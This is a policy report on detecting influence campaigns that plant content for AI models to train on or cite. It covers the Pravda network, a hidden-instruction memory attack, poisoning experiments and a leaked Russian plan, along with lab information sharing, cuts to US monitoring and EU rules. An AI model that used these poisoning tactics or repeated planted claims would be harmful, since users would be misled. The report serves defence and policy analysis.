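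CAISI has a working channel to the labs. In 2025 its staff reported two security flaws in ChatGPT's agent to OpenAI, which fixed them within one business day. CAISI could use the same channel to report that ChatGPT was citing planted websites, but no one there is assigned to look for them.

Britain's AI Security Institute comes closest, but it is a research body that studies how an attack on a model could work and does not track who is attempting one. It worked on the experiment with 250 poisoned documents and has run large studies of how well chatbots persuade people. But when the government renamed it in February 2025, ministers listed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse as its concerns and said it would not focus on freedom of speech.

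| Channel | Status | Influence operations | Content planted for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Signed by March 2025 | Not a stated focus | Arguably, as an attack on a model |
| AI-ISAC | Recommended in July 2025 | No | Only where it threatens infrastructure |
| CAISI | Under its present name since June 2025 | Only through adversaries' AI systems | No, unless it creates a security flaw |
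| UK AI Security Institute | Under its present name since February 2025 | Research on persuasion | Research on poisoning |
| Direct ties between companies | Used in several 2026 cases | Yes | No published example |

Only the direct ties clearly cover influence operations, and they have no charter, membership list or published record. The Meta, OpenAI and WhatsApp leads also came through these ties.

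### What the law protects

A company that shares information about someone risks being wrong or being sued by that person. For cyberattacks, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses these risks. A company that shares a "cyber threat indicator" under the Act's rules is protected from lawsuits over the sharing, and other privacy statutes don't prevent it. The Act also exempts such exchanges between competitors from antitrust law. In return, the company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

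The Act's definitions exclude most influence operations. The Act defines a threat as an action that may harm the security or integrity of an information system or its data, and that the First Amendment does not protect. It also excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, as in many of the labs' influence cases, where the operator used a chatbot for a forbidden purpose without hacking anyone.

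Suppose that the people behind the villa article had also sent the minister a fake login page to steal her email password. The address of that page would be a cyber threat indicator, so a lab could share it with full protection. The address of the website that carried the article would not be an indicator, even if both sites were on the same server.

Campaigns aimed at models are harder to classify. A hidden instruction that makes an assistant remember a company as trustworthy looks like tampering with a system, but an article on a public website that the lab's own crawler copied looks much more like speech.

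The Act's protection has also become unreliable. The Act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it that November in the bill that ended a government shutdown. In early 2026 Congress extended it only to September 30, 2026, so protection after that date depends on another renewal. When such a law lapses, companies' lawyers become more cautious, though sharing does not stop immediately.

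Outside the Act, ordinary privacy law applies. The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what a provider of communication services may reveal about its customers. It is stricter about the content of messages than about account records, and stricter about giving records to American governments than to private parties. It is debatable whether the law covers chatbots, because a prompt typed to a company's own machine may not count as a protected communication. If it does, a lab could hand an operator's registration details to Meta more freely than to the FBI, which would normally need legal process or an emergency. The 1986 law also has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights and property, which labs could invoke against somebody abusing their service.

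In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to data that reveal a person's political opinions, and an account full of political prompts may reveal them. A lab can usually satisfy these rules by sharing less. The domain of a fake newspaper or the name of an invented reporter doesn't identify a real person, and another lab needs only the domain to clean a training dataset. The law is therefore a better reason to withhold prompts and real names than lists of websites.

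### Officials and companies after *Murthy v. Missouri*

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued the Biden administration, arguing that officials had pressed platforms to remove lawful posts about subjects such as COVID-19 and elections. In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana barred many agencies from urging platforms to take down protected speech, but his order expressly allowed officials to warn companies about national security threats and foreign attempts to influence elections.

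Although the judge had exempted foreign election interference from the order, Meta reported that November that the federal government had paused information sharing on the subject in July. Presumably no individual official wanted to test the limits of the exemption. The FBI resumed contact in 2024, after the Supreme Court had suspended the order.

In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the government in *Murthy v. Missouri* because the plaintiffs lacked standing. They had not shown that officials were likely to cause platforms to restrict their posts in the future. The Court therefore did not decide when persuasion by an official becomes coercion. A month earlier, in a case about New York's insurance regulator and the National Rifle Association, it had unanimously confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech.

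The Trump administration then restricted officials through an executive order of January 20, 2025, which forbids federal employees to facilitate any conduct that would unconstitutionally abridge Americans' speech. The administration also closed several of the offices that used to make such contacts. In March 2026 the government settled the original lawsuit with a ten-year consent decree. It bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the federal cybersecurity agency from threatening social media companies with punishment to get protected speech removed.

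None of this forbids an official from telling OpenAI that a website belongs to Russian intelligence. Foreign operatives abroad have no First Amendment rights. But covert operators like to amplify what Americans already think, as the accounts that complained about data centers did, so a list of suspect accounts or websites can easily include an American's. An official who sends such a list takes a personal risk and gains little. Consistent with this, none of Anthropic's nine influence cases began with a government tip. Sharing information in the other direction seems easier, as OpenAI's October statement suggests, because a company that volunteers information is not under pressure from anyone.

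### Who hears about what

No law obliged Meta to alert OpenAI or OpenAI to alert Anthropic, and no company publishes how many tips it received, ignored or never sent. Sharing probably depends a good deal on personal connections. Ben Nimmo led threat intelligence at Meta before he joined OpenAI in 2024, and the field is small enough that many investigators have worked together. Such a connection may not have produced the "No Bell" lead, but it suggests why a tip from Meta would reach the right people quickly, and why a newspaper in Ghana that has received a strange article from a Dr Godsin might not know whom to call.

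Most known exchanges concern covert operators working for foreign states, but the Kenyan and Bangladeshi cases were domestic. Concealment seems to matter more than nationality. Even when Anthropic shared indicators about Russian state broadcasters, which are public outlets, the users had hidden who they were.

This information sharing misses openly funded campaigns, even when the contract mentions chatbots, as it does for Brad Parscale's websites for Israel. Investigators have no hidden link to uncover and pass on, and the sites may not violate any lab's rules. The labs have published no case of one lab warning another about a website because a chatbot had cited it.

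There is a good case for keeping this sharing informal. A tip by email can lead to a ban within days, whereas a formal body would need procedures for submitting, checking and appealing claims. INPACT, a small research group with sources to protect, might not qualify to join an official center, or might not want to if a court could demand the center's records. A formal body would also have to define an influence operation in writing. Governments and lobbies would fight over that definition, and whoever controlled it could use it against opponents.

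Membership bodies are also easy targets for lawsuits. In August 2024 the social network X sued the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an advertising industry group, for allegedly organizing a boycott, and the group shut down within days. Labs that agreed to drop the same publishers from their search tools could face a similar claim. The claim would be much weaker if each lab received the same evidence and decided for itself.

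Most of these arguments are against a body that makes decisions, and they apply less to a shared list of domains with the evidence attached, which each lab could use or ignore. Informal sharing also has a drawback that nobody can measure, because there is no record of tips that never arrive. The companies in the 2026 cases are large American firms with their own investigation teams. Mistral, whose models did worst in the Estonian propaganda test, appears in none of the published exchanges, and neither do the many businesses that build chatbots on downloaded models and have no threat team.

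## The shrinking of public monitoring and what it leaves unseen

A lab can receive a tip about an influence campaign only if someone has found the campaign. Since 2023, many of the people who looked for influence operations, mostly in the United States, have had their offices closed or lost their grants or access to data. Few of them worked on campaigns aimed at models, so these losses have hurt detection of such campaigns less directly than it might seem.

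### Closures in the US government

The FBI formed its Foreign Influence Task Force in 2017, the year after Russian hacking and propaganda caught the bureau off guard. CNN (2026) reports that the team had about 30 people and told Facebook and Twitter what foreign spies were doing on their platforms. Attorney General Pam Bondi dissolved it in February 2025, citing "more pressing priorities" and the risk of "further weaponization". The FBI says its counterintelligence division and field offices still work on foreign influence cases, but current and former officials told CNN that the order discourages agents from pursuing them.

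Bondi's order also limited criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage. Filings under that law exposed both Israeli publishing campaigns. Clock Tower X and Piro both registered after the order, so the register still reveals some campaigns, but a contractor who wants to stay hidden now faces less risk of prosecution.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had passed local election offices warnings about foreign threats in every federal election since 2018. In February 2025 it put its foreign disinformation staff and ten regional election advisers on leave, according to two unnamed sources cited by Michigan Public (2025). In March the administration cut $10 million from two cybersecurity programs, one serving state and local election officials, OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025)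 reported. By July 2026 the agency had lost about a third of its workforce, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026). ProPublica found that CISA eventually fired or transferred every employee who specialized in elections.

Congress has resisted some of this. In April 2026 it told CISA to continue its election program and to fund the center that circulates threat warnings among election offices. Two Democrats, Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Joseph Morelle, complained in a September letter that the center had received none of the more than $39.6 million appropriated for it and had switched to paid membership, which poorer counties cannot afford (Office of Senator Padilla (2026)). The White House wants to end the election program in 2027 and cut 867 positions at the agency. Congress would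 have to agree, and Nextgov's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) notes that lawmakers greatly reduced the cuts the White House sought the year before.

CISA started rebuilding in 2026. *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that some election officials said the help came too late, though Arizona still planned to accept it. On Election Day in 2024, the agency ran a war room and briefed reporters every few hours. *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes the *New York Times*, which expected the agency to be "largely absent" on November 3, 2026.

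The State Department's Global Engagement Center tracked propaganda aimed at audiences abroad. It had a budget of $61 million and more than 120 staff, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*. Congress let its mandate expire in December 2024. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor, which had 40 employees by Truthout's count, in April 2025.

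The Foreign Malign Influence Center was part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. It turned secret intelligence into public warnings. Days before the 2024 US election, it publicized Russia's role in AI-generated videos on X that purported to show voter fraud. In August 2025 the director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that other parts of ODNI would absorb the center's core work, saving at least $7 million a year. By law the center can exist until the end of 2028, but Emerson Brooking of DFRLab, quoted in Newsday, said Gabbard was ending it "in all but name". Just Security's *What Just Happened?* calls it the last federal unit dedicated to tracking foreign influence.

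Two days before the 2026 midterms, CNN found that federal channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016, according to Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026).

### Lost data, grants and visas

Outside researchers lost monitoring tools before the government closed its own monitoring offices. Meta's CrowdTangle showed which public Facebook pages and groups had shared a link, when they shared it, and how users responded. A reporter suspicious of the villa article could paste in its address and see which page posted it first, often one run by the campaign's operator. Meta shut CrowdTangle down in August 2024. Its replacement is open only to approved academic and nonprofit researchers, which excludes most newsrooms. X ended free access to its data in 2023 and began charging large users about $42,000 a month, more than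 many university groups spend on a researcher in half a year.

The Stanford Internet Observatory was one of the best-known academic teams studying coordinated manipulation. During the 2020 election it helped run a partnership that reported false claims about voting to the platforms. It then faced Republican-led congressional investigations and private lawsuits, and Stanford spent millions of dollars on lawyers. The founding director left in 2023, the university did not renew the research manager's contract in 2024, and the election work ended. Stanford denied dismantling the observatory, saying its work on child safety would continue.

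In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of US academic research, said it would no longer support work on misinformation that could be used to infringe on protected speech. It canceled more than a thousand grants that spring. Most were unrelated to propaganda, and courts later restored some, but a researcher planning a three-year project on planted content can no longer count on the foundation for funding.

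Immigration law became another source of pressure. In May 2025 the State Department announced a policy of denying visas to people it held responsible for censoring Americans, and told consular officers to check whether applicants had worked on content moderation. In December it extended the policy to permanent residents and barred five Europeans. PBS names them as the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, two leaders of the German group HateAid, and Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), the group that urged chatbot operators to exclude sites tied to hostile states.

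On July 14, 2026, federal judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while a lawsuit by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research proceeds. He found that the policy discriminated by viewpoint, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026). The government argued that it was protecting Americans from coercion by foreign officials, and Boasberg accepted that this might be a legitimate aim. The institute, whose lawyers represent the researchers, says that some noncitizens stopped or narrowed their work and others stopped speaking about it in public. The institute has an interest in making the harm look large, but the court did find that the policy had injured the coalition itself.

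NewsGuard, the source of the 33 percent figure for chatbots that repeated Pravda claims, has come under pressure as well. The Federal Trade Commission demanded its records in 2025, and NewsGuard sued the commission in 2026.

### The argument that these offices censored Americans

Rubio said the State Department office had spent millions of dollars to "actively silence and censor the voices of Americans". Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the office's predecessor "an un-American assault on free speech" in the committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025). Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, told Congress that CISA's election program had infringed the First Amendment rights of Trump's supporters, according to MeriTalk.

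The concern behind these statements is worth considering. The Constitution forbids the government to suppress lawful speech, but an official who tells a platform that a post looks like a foreign operation gives it a reason to remove the post, and may get the same result without issuing an order. The official may be wrong, and the author may be an American who happens to agree with Moscow and will probably never learn of the government's role in the removal.

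The best evidence for the argument is a mistake that Twitter and Meta made in October 2020. Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story about the contents of a laptop that had belonged to Joe Biden's son Hunter. It reversed the decision within days, and reporters later confirmed that much of the material was genuine. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that the FBI had warned Meta about possible Russian disinformation concerning the Biden family, and that Meta should not have reduced the story's reach. Nobody needed to order the companies to suppress the story, because they had applied a general warning to the wrong case.

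ODNI's *Fact Sheet* cites this episode as evidence against the Foreign Malign Influence Center. It alleges that the center's forerunner coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google on their responses to the story, but it includes no message or document showing what officials asked for. It also accuses "the previous administration" of using the center and its forerunners to censor opponents, although the episode took place in October 2020, when Donald Trump was president.

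There is also evidence against CISA, though it is less dramatic. In 2020 the agency sent social media companies posts containing false information about voting, many of them from Americans. CNN reports that both Republican and Democratic election officials had urged it to do so. A false polling date is about the easiest case for intervention, but the posts were still domestic speech, and it is reasonable to want someone other than the federal government to report them.

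The case against the State Department's center concerns the organizations it funded. Texas and two conservative outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, sued the department in 2023 for funding GDI and NewsGuard, whose ratings they said would "render disfavored press outlets unprofitable". GDI had put both outlets on a list of the ten riskiest American news sites for advertisers, together with the libertarian magazine *Reason*, which is a strange choice for a list about disinformation. Reuters noted that Rubio's statement gave no details of how the office had silenced anyone, and Democrats and some Republicans had defended the center's work on Russia and China.

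The Supreme Court did not settle this dispute in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Gabbard's separate claim that the intelligence center was redundant is easier to test. ODNI says two of its other offices already monitor foreign influence. The Brennan Center replies that the duties are now fragmented across several offices. About five months after Gabbard's announcement, CNN reported that ODNI had not answered when asked whether it still had a senior specialist on foreign influence.

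On this evidence, the critics had good grounds for rules about what officials may say to platforms, but much weaker grounds for ending efforts to find foreign operations. Rubio himself said the right response to falsehoods was to counter them with facts. Someone has to establish those facts, and a public report on who runs a network of websites does not remove anyone's speech.

The worry does apply to AI labs, and in one respect it is stronger there. An author can usually tell when a platform deletes a post, but a website's owner receives no notice when a lab drops the site from its training data or its chatbot's search, and sees at most a slight fall in visits. If an official's list led labs to drop a site belonging to an ordinary American with unpopular views, people outside the labs might never find out.

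### Who still looks for operations

France's VIGINUM, which exposed the Pravda network, has grown since its creation in 2021. It belongs to the prime minister's national security secretariat, has a few dozen staff and publishes technical reports that include domains and screenshots. The French state funds it, so it does not depend on grants. Its job is to protect France, so it investigates operations in other countries mainly when French interests are at stake.

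The European Union's diplomatic service has tracked Russian disinformation since 2015 and publishes a searchable database of cases. In November 2025 the European Commission presented its European Democracy Shield, a plan that includes a center to connect national agencies. Participation in the center is voluntary for member states. Sweden has had a Psychological Defence Agency since 2022, which is responsible for both detection and public education. Estonia spreads the work among its government communications office, its security services and volunteers such as Propastop.

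Private firms and universities also still monitor influence campaigns. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, found that between March 2025 and January 2026 one Russian network set up at least 200 fake websites aimed at the United States, France and other countries. Alethea, a firm that tracks disinformation, noticed Chinese state media accounts amplifying Trump's attacks on a candidate for mayor of New York. Vanderbilt University published documents leaked from a Chinese company that had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress. These organizations cannot order a platform or a lab to do anything, so the censorship argument has less force against them.

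Monitoring groups outside government have less secure funding than VIGINUM, and how they are funded affects what the public sees. Recorded Future, Alethea and NewsGuard sell their findings, so clients may learn of an operation first. ISD and DFRLab rely on governments, foundations and companies. Newsrooms need subscribers, donors or advertisers, and fact-checkers in the United States lost an important customer when Meta ended its paid fact-checking program there in 2025.

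The administration also dismantled much of Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster. The broadcaster's 2023 reporting on the fake obituary of Jie Lijian matched a boast that OpenAI later found in a ChatGPT account. Without such reporting, a lab has nothing to compare a boast like that with.

### The steps that lost their observers

Different observers could see different stages of a campaign aimed at a model, and the cuts to public monitoring affected some of those observers much more than others.

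| Step in detection | What has gone | Who can still do it | Whether a lab could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding new domains | Part of the work of the State Department, the FBI and university teams | VIGINUM, security firms, newsrooms | Largely, from its own crawl |
| Establishing who runs them | The center that made intelligence public, and the FBI's specialist team | European agencies, remaining FBI units, leaks | Seldom, unless the operators also use its model |
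| Following a claim across platforms | CrowdTangle, cheap data from X, the FBI's regular contacts with platforms | The platforms, approved researchers | No, except Google and Meta on their own platforms |
| Learning who paid | Much of the threat of prosecution under the foreign agents law | Reporters who read the public register | No |
| Publishing a reliable correction | Federal public warnings, some funding for fact-checkers | News media, European agencies | Only in part |

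The shrinking of public monitoring has done the least harm to finding domains. All four of the American offices were still open when VIGINUM exposed the Pravda network in February 2024. They may have known about it, but none of them had told the public. A lab with a good record of when its crawler first visited each site could do most of this work itself.

Attribution suffered more. Darren Linvill, who co-directs a Clemson University team that investigates influence campaigns, told Florida Politics that only the FBI could do certain parts of the work. An investigator with a court order can obtain bank records or the contents of a server, and an intelligence agency may intercept the operators' messages. In 2024 the Justice Department seized domains used by Russian trolls, and military hackers then slowed the trolls' operations by attacking their servers, according to CNN's sources. The remaining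 agencies could still do these things, but fewer people are now looking for targets.

A lab that only wants to protect its chatbot can often do so without knowing who is behind a campaign. It can see that the Pravda sites copy sanctioned outlets and hide their owner without knowing that a company in Crimea runs them. The Burke Institute was harder to judge, because copied scholarship and a slanted index could have been the work of a vain academic. OpenAI connected it to Russia through its operators' ChatGPT accounts. If they had written their posts with a downloaded model, connecting it to Russia would have required the kind of evidence that intelligence agencies collect.

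Outside investigators lost the most in their ability to follow a claim across platforms, which is also where a lab can do the least. Posts that link to a planted article help search engines find it, and they show whether fifty accounts found the villa story separately or one operator pushed it. Investigators can still search the open web. ISD didn't need any platform's permission to find the 919 websites that linked to Pravda articles.

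The loss of public corrections may matter more for chatbots than the loss of secret intelligence, because chatbots rely heavily on fact-checking sites. CISA used to run a website, Rumor Control, that rebutted false claims about elections, and the intelligence center's warnings gave newspapers something to report. If officials and fact-checkers publish fewer such pages, a new rumor stays a data void for longer.

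Auditors also depend on public monitoring to choose their questions. Linvill and a colleague at Clemson documented Storm-1516, a Russian operation that spread stories about Ukrainian officials buying villas and yachts with Western aid. Sadeghi reports that NewsGuard then asked ten chatbots about the stories and that several repeated them as fact. If researchers document fewer such stories, chatbots could look safer in tests even as users see more propaganda.

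Reporting has established that election officials get fewer federal warnings, that some researchers have left the field, and that reporters can no longer search Facebook as they did. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also describes weaker cooperation between the government and industry. But nobody has shown that a planted claim reached a chatbot's users because one of these offices had closed, and there is no public record of any of the four warning a lab about planted content while it was open. The American Sunlight Project warned about the Pravda network in February 2025, the same month that Bondi dissolved the FBI team. The government closed its offices just as the problem was becoming known, so there is no earlier record of their work on it to compare with.

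Discoveries have even become more frequent since then, with the Parscale websites in 2025 and the Hanover Institute in 2026. But both had left a contract or a filing in a public register, so they are poor evidence about covert campaigns. Longer delays in exposing covert networks would be a better sign of damage, but measuring those delays will take years.

The Brennan Center suggests that AI and social media companies should make up part of the shortfall by searching harder and reporting regularly on the scale of what they find. Labs already do much of this when operators use the labs' own models. For planted content, a lab could take over the first step in the table but would still need others to do the rest.

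### Languages and regions with the fewest observers

A language is vulnerable when it lacks reliable text or people checking what appears in it, and some languages have only one of these problems. Sadeghi points to tests by the *Times* of London and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. These languages have little text online, but the Nordic countries have capable agencies and newspapers. After Russian state media invented a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen and reported his death in Ukraine, NewsGuard asked the Danish military, which denied that he existed. Several chatbots had repeated the story, but there was soon a denial to cite.

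Russian, Chinese and Spanish have plenty of text, but chatbots did worse in these three than in the other languages when NewsGuard tested seven in January 2025. Sadeghi attributes this partly to weaker fact-checking and to the amount of state-affiliated material. Spanish matters to the United States as well as to Latin America, where the operators of Dark Clark worked for some time before OpenAI exposed them.

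Both shortages are probably worst in parts of Africa and Asia. State media supply more than a sixth of the Uyghur pages in one large training dataset, and Xinjiang has no independent press to balance them. The State Department's center had looked at some of these places, and in February 2024 it publicly described African Initiative, a Russian news agency that spread false stories about American health programs. VIGINUM covers Russian activity in French-speaking Africa when it harms France. The other known African cases came from leaked documents, a few small research groups and the labs themselves.

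The output audits leave the same gap. The Pravda network publishes in more than eighty languages, while the tests by NewsGuard, ISD, Demos and the Estonian institute together cover about eight, none of them African or South Asian. The labs have users in many of the other languages and could test those languages themselves. They would still need local reporters to identify false stories, and many of those reporters' newsrooms relied on grants from the US Agency for International Development, which the administration dismantled in 2025.

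## Institutional arrangements for lasting detection

The American monitoring offices closed because one administration wanted to close them, and a lab's investigators keep their jobs only as long as the company wants to pay them. An arrangement for detecting campaigns aimed at models has to survive both kinds of decision and be useful while it lasts. Five tests seem reasonable:

- It has access to training data, retrieval logs and customer accounts, because a campaign may leave traces in only one of them.
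- It is independent of the labs it examines and of the government of the day.
- It has money it can count on for several years, since exposing a covert network can take that long.
- The law protects its staff and members from lawsuits and retaliation over honest work.
- It publishes what it finds, with enough evidence for outsiders to check.

No existing organization passes all five. Access and independence are especially hard to combine, because the labs own the records and rarely let anyone else read them.

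### Voluntary lab teams

Using the labs' own teams is the cheapest arrangement because they already exist. Their investigators read the accounts, and other teams at the lab hold the crawls and retrieval logs. A lab could pass the access test just by letting its investigators search all three.

AI labs have no duty to continue their threat reports, and Twitter's example shows the risk of relying on goodwill. From October 2018, Twitter published archives of posts from state-backed accounts it had removed, and academics used them for much of their research on influence operations. Twitter had no duty to continue the releases, which stopped after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022.

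DFRLab proposes that developers audit archives such as Common Crawl and filter out harmful material before training. It expects small companies and developers of open-weights models to need this most, because they rely more on public archives and tend to filter them less rigorously. These developers are also the least likely to employ investigators, so a voluntary arrangement would mostly protect the users of the richest labs.

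The Cipher Brief argues that the market will never fix the problem. Search companies fought spam because it drove users away, but planted content sits in data voids that few users visit, and a company can treat a 5 percent error rate as commercially acceptable. The article calls for a "formal national security mandate" to replace voluntary practice, but it doesn't specify which agency would hold the mandate or what labs would have to do. Google's extension of its spam rules to AI answers in May 2026 is a partial counterexample, since no law required it. But unlike most labs, Google already had a spam team and a search business to protect.

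The article also offers evidence of intent that researchers lacked when they first argued about the Pravda network. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under Western sanctions. The documents describe "Project 2026", a plan for Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks that would shape what search engines and AI systems treat as reliable. They weaken the case for waiting until labs have a commercial reason to look for such campaigns, although they do not concern TigerWeb, the company behind the Pravda sites, and do not show that the plan succeeded.

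### An industry body funded by its members

Banks share warnings through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which they founded in 1999 after a presidential directive encouraged such centers. Members pay dues that rise with their size, and they can report an attack without revealing their names to competitors. Scaled dues would suit AI companies, because a small developer needs the warnings as much as OpenAI does.

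The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism is a closer precedent. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017, and its members share hashes, short codes computed from files, so that each can find copies of a terrorist video without receiving the video itself. Labs could do the same with text. One lab would compute codes for the overlapping five-word runs in a Pravda article, and the others would search their own crawls for matching codes without disclosing what else they had collected.

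In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video within a day and shared codes identifying more than 800 altered versions with other companies. This helped, but people kept making versions that the existing codes did not match. Codes for text would not match translations at all, and the Pravda network translates nearly everything it publishes.

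The forum also had to decide what counted as terrorism. At first it relied on a United Nations sanctions list, so the companies did not have to judge for themselves. That list mostly covers groups tied to al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and the Taliban, so it was little help in identifying white supremacists such as the Christchurch attacker, and the forum later added other categories. A body for influence operations could likewise start from EU sanctions, which cover RT, Sputnik and TigerWeb but not the Hanover Institute or the International Burke Institute.

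In *Cooperate to detect 'LLM grooming,' EU official tells AI companies*, Bertuzzi (2026) reports that the official, Chiara Zannini, called in April for AI developers to work together to detect LLM grooming. The leading American labs already fund the Frontier Model Forum and could extend its information-sharing agreement to planted content, so developers would not need a new organization.

Such a body would probably fail on independence and publication. It would readily circulate a hostile domain that one member had found, but it would be much less likely to announce that a member's chatbot had cited that domain more often than any rival chatbot, because that member helps pay its staff.

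### A public agency with a narrow mandate

VIGINUM, the French service, is better at publishing its work than most security agencies, but it lacks access to private data. Its report *Défis et opportunités de l'intelligence artificielle* cites the 2021 decree that lets the agency analyze publicly accessible content on online platforms. VIGINUM cannot read a lab's logs or a suspect's email.

Nicolas Roche, who heads the secretariat that includes VIGINUM, explained its other limits at a closed hearing in April 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 68*, 2026). VIGINUM investigates only operations that come from abroad, which protects it from accusations of spying on conversations among French people. It is not an intelligence service. The national data protection authority oversees it, and an ethics committee reports publicly on its work.

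Early in 2026 the government loosened two of the rules on VIGINUM. It could previously collect data only from social networks with more than 5 million visitors a month, but can now also monitor the small platforms where some operations begin, and it can keep data somewhat longer. In return, the ethics committee gained more power to supervise daily data collection and must publish an opinion on each annual report. Other countries could also pair wider powers with closer supervision.

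The agency is small, though it reached 60 staff in 2025 when it had expected 53, according to a budget report by the French Sénat. Between September 2024 and early August 2025 it sent 164 documents to other parts of government. Of these, 128 recorded a detection, 32 analyzed a threat, and four described an operation in full. The agency gets three more posts for 2026, according to a second Sénat budget paper, *Mission « Direction de l'action du Gouvernement »* (2025).

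VIGINUM's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, told the French research institute IRIS (2026) that four foreign operations had targeted the March 2026 municipal elections and that known pro-Russian groups ran two of them. A private company in Israel that sells destabilization campaigns ran another, which attacked the left-wing party La France insoumise through a network of websites and social media accounts. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 69* (2026), Dhiver told deputies that open sources had not revealed who paid for it. VIGINUM's restraint about methods therefore limits what it can learn, since an investigator with a court order might have found the client.

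The Haut-commissariat à la stratégie et au plan, the French government's planning body, calls VIGINUM essential but purely reactive in *Contre les ingérences, pour un nouveau bouclier démocratique, français et européen !* (2026). The government plans to go further by turning VIGINUM's data team into a center of expertise on AI and information manipulation and setting up a permanent forum with platforms and AI companies. It also plans a public, machine-readable register of websites that clearly serve foreign operations, with a procedure for publishers to contest their inclusion. A lab could load that register into its crawler and search tool on the day of publication.

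VIGINUM's weak point is its dependence on the government. It answers to the prime minister's office and exists by decree, so a hostile government could quickly shrink it or change its task. A statute might not help much, since the US Foreign Malign Influence Center had one and lost its work anyway. VIGINUM will monitor France's April 2027 presidential election for foreign interference, and the winner will control its budget.

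### Legal duties on the labs

ChatGPT is now subject to the strictest part of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). On August 31, 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT is a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It could be fined up to 6 percent of its global revenue, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) counts 28 services that now have these duties.

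OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks that its service poses to elections, public security and fundamental rights, and pay for an independent audit every year. It must also give outsiders access to some of its data, which matters most for detection. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two ways for researchers to get this data. Researchers vetted by a regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface.

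A vetted researcher could, for example, ask how many answers to users in Poland linked to any of the 150 or so Pravda sites in a given month. OpenAI could answer from its retrieval logs without revealing any conversations, or it could object within 15 days that it lacks the data or that releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch already uses vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

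The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unsettled whether the designation also covers answers that the model writes from its weights. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the law requires OpenAI to assess "related systems", which could include the chat function, and that training data affects the quality of what users read. Their argument is sensible, but the Commission has not said whether it agrees. The law therefore almost certainly covers retrieval poisoning but may not cover training-data poisoning.

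Enforcement is slow. In December 2025, two years after opening the case, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for denying researchers access to public data. The first platforms under the law published their audits about fifteen months after their duties began, and on that timetable ChatGPT's first audit would appear around April 2028. Reporters Without Borders wants the Commission to move faster and, according to The Insider, has called for an investigation into whether OpenAI is meeting its duty to prevent disinformation risks, and for infringement proceedings against the other chatbot companies.

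Two other sets of laws deal with training and with accidents. The table gives what each covers.

| Law | Who must comply | What it requires | What it would reveal about planted content |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | ChatGPT's search from January 2027; Google Search and Bing already | Risk assessments, yearly audits, data for researchers | Citations of known sites, if a researcher asks |
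| EU AI Act, training summaries | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | A public summary of training content, with the largest domains the company scraped | Some domains |
| EU AI Act, incident reports | Companies with the most powerful models | Reports of serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | Little, because the incident must cause grave harm such as death or a breach of fundamental rights |
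| California SB 53 | Companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | A published safety framework (largest companies only) and reports of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Almost nothing |
| California AB 2013 | Companies that offer generative AI to Californians | A general description of training datasets | Names of datasets, seldom of websites |

The AI Act's training summary is the most useful item after researcher access. The Commission's template requires a company to list the top 10 percent of the domains it scraped, by amount of content. Small companies can list 5 percent or 1,000 domains. An average site in a monthly Common Crawl archive has roughly 50 pages, so a site with thousands of pages would easily make the list. Anyone could compare the list with the domains VIGINUM has published.

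The domain list has a loophole because it covers only what the company scraped itself. If the company took the Pravda pages from Common Crawl, the summary would name only Common Crawl. Models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. The clause of the Act that names data poisoning applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and not to an ordinary chatbot.

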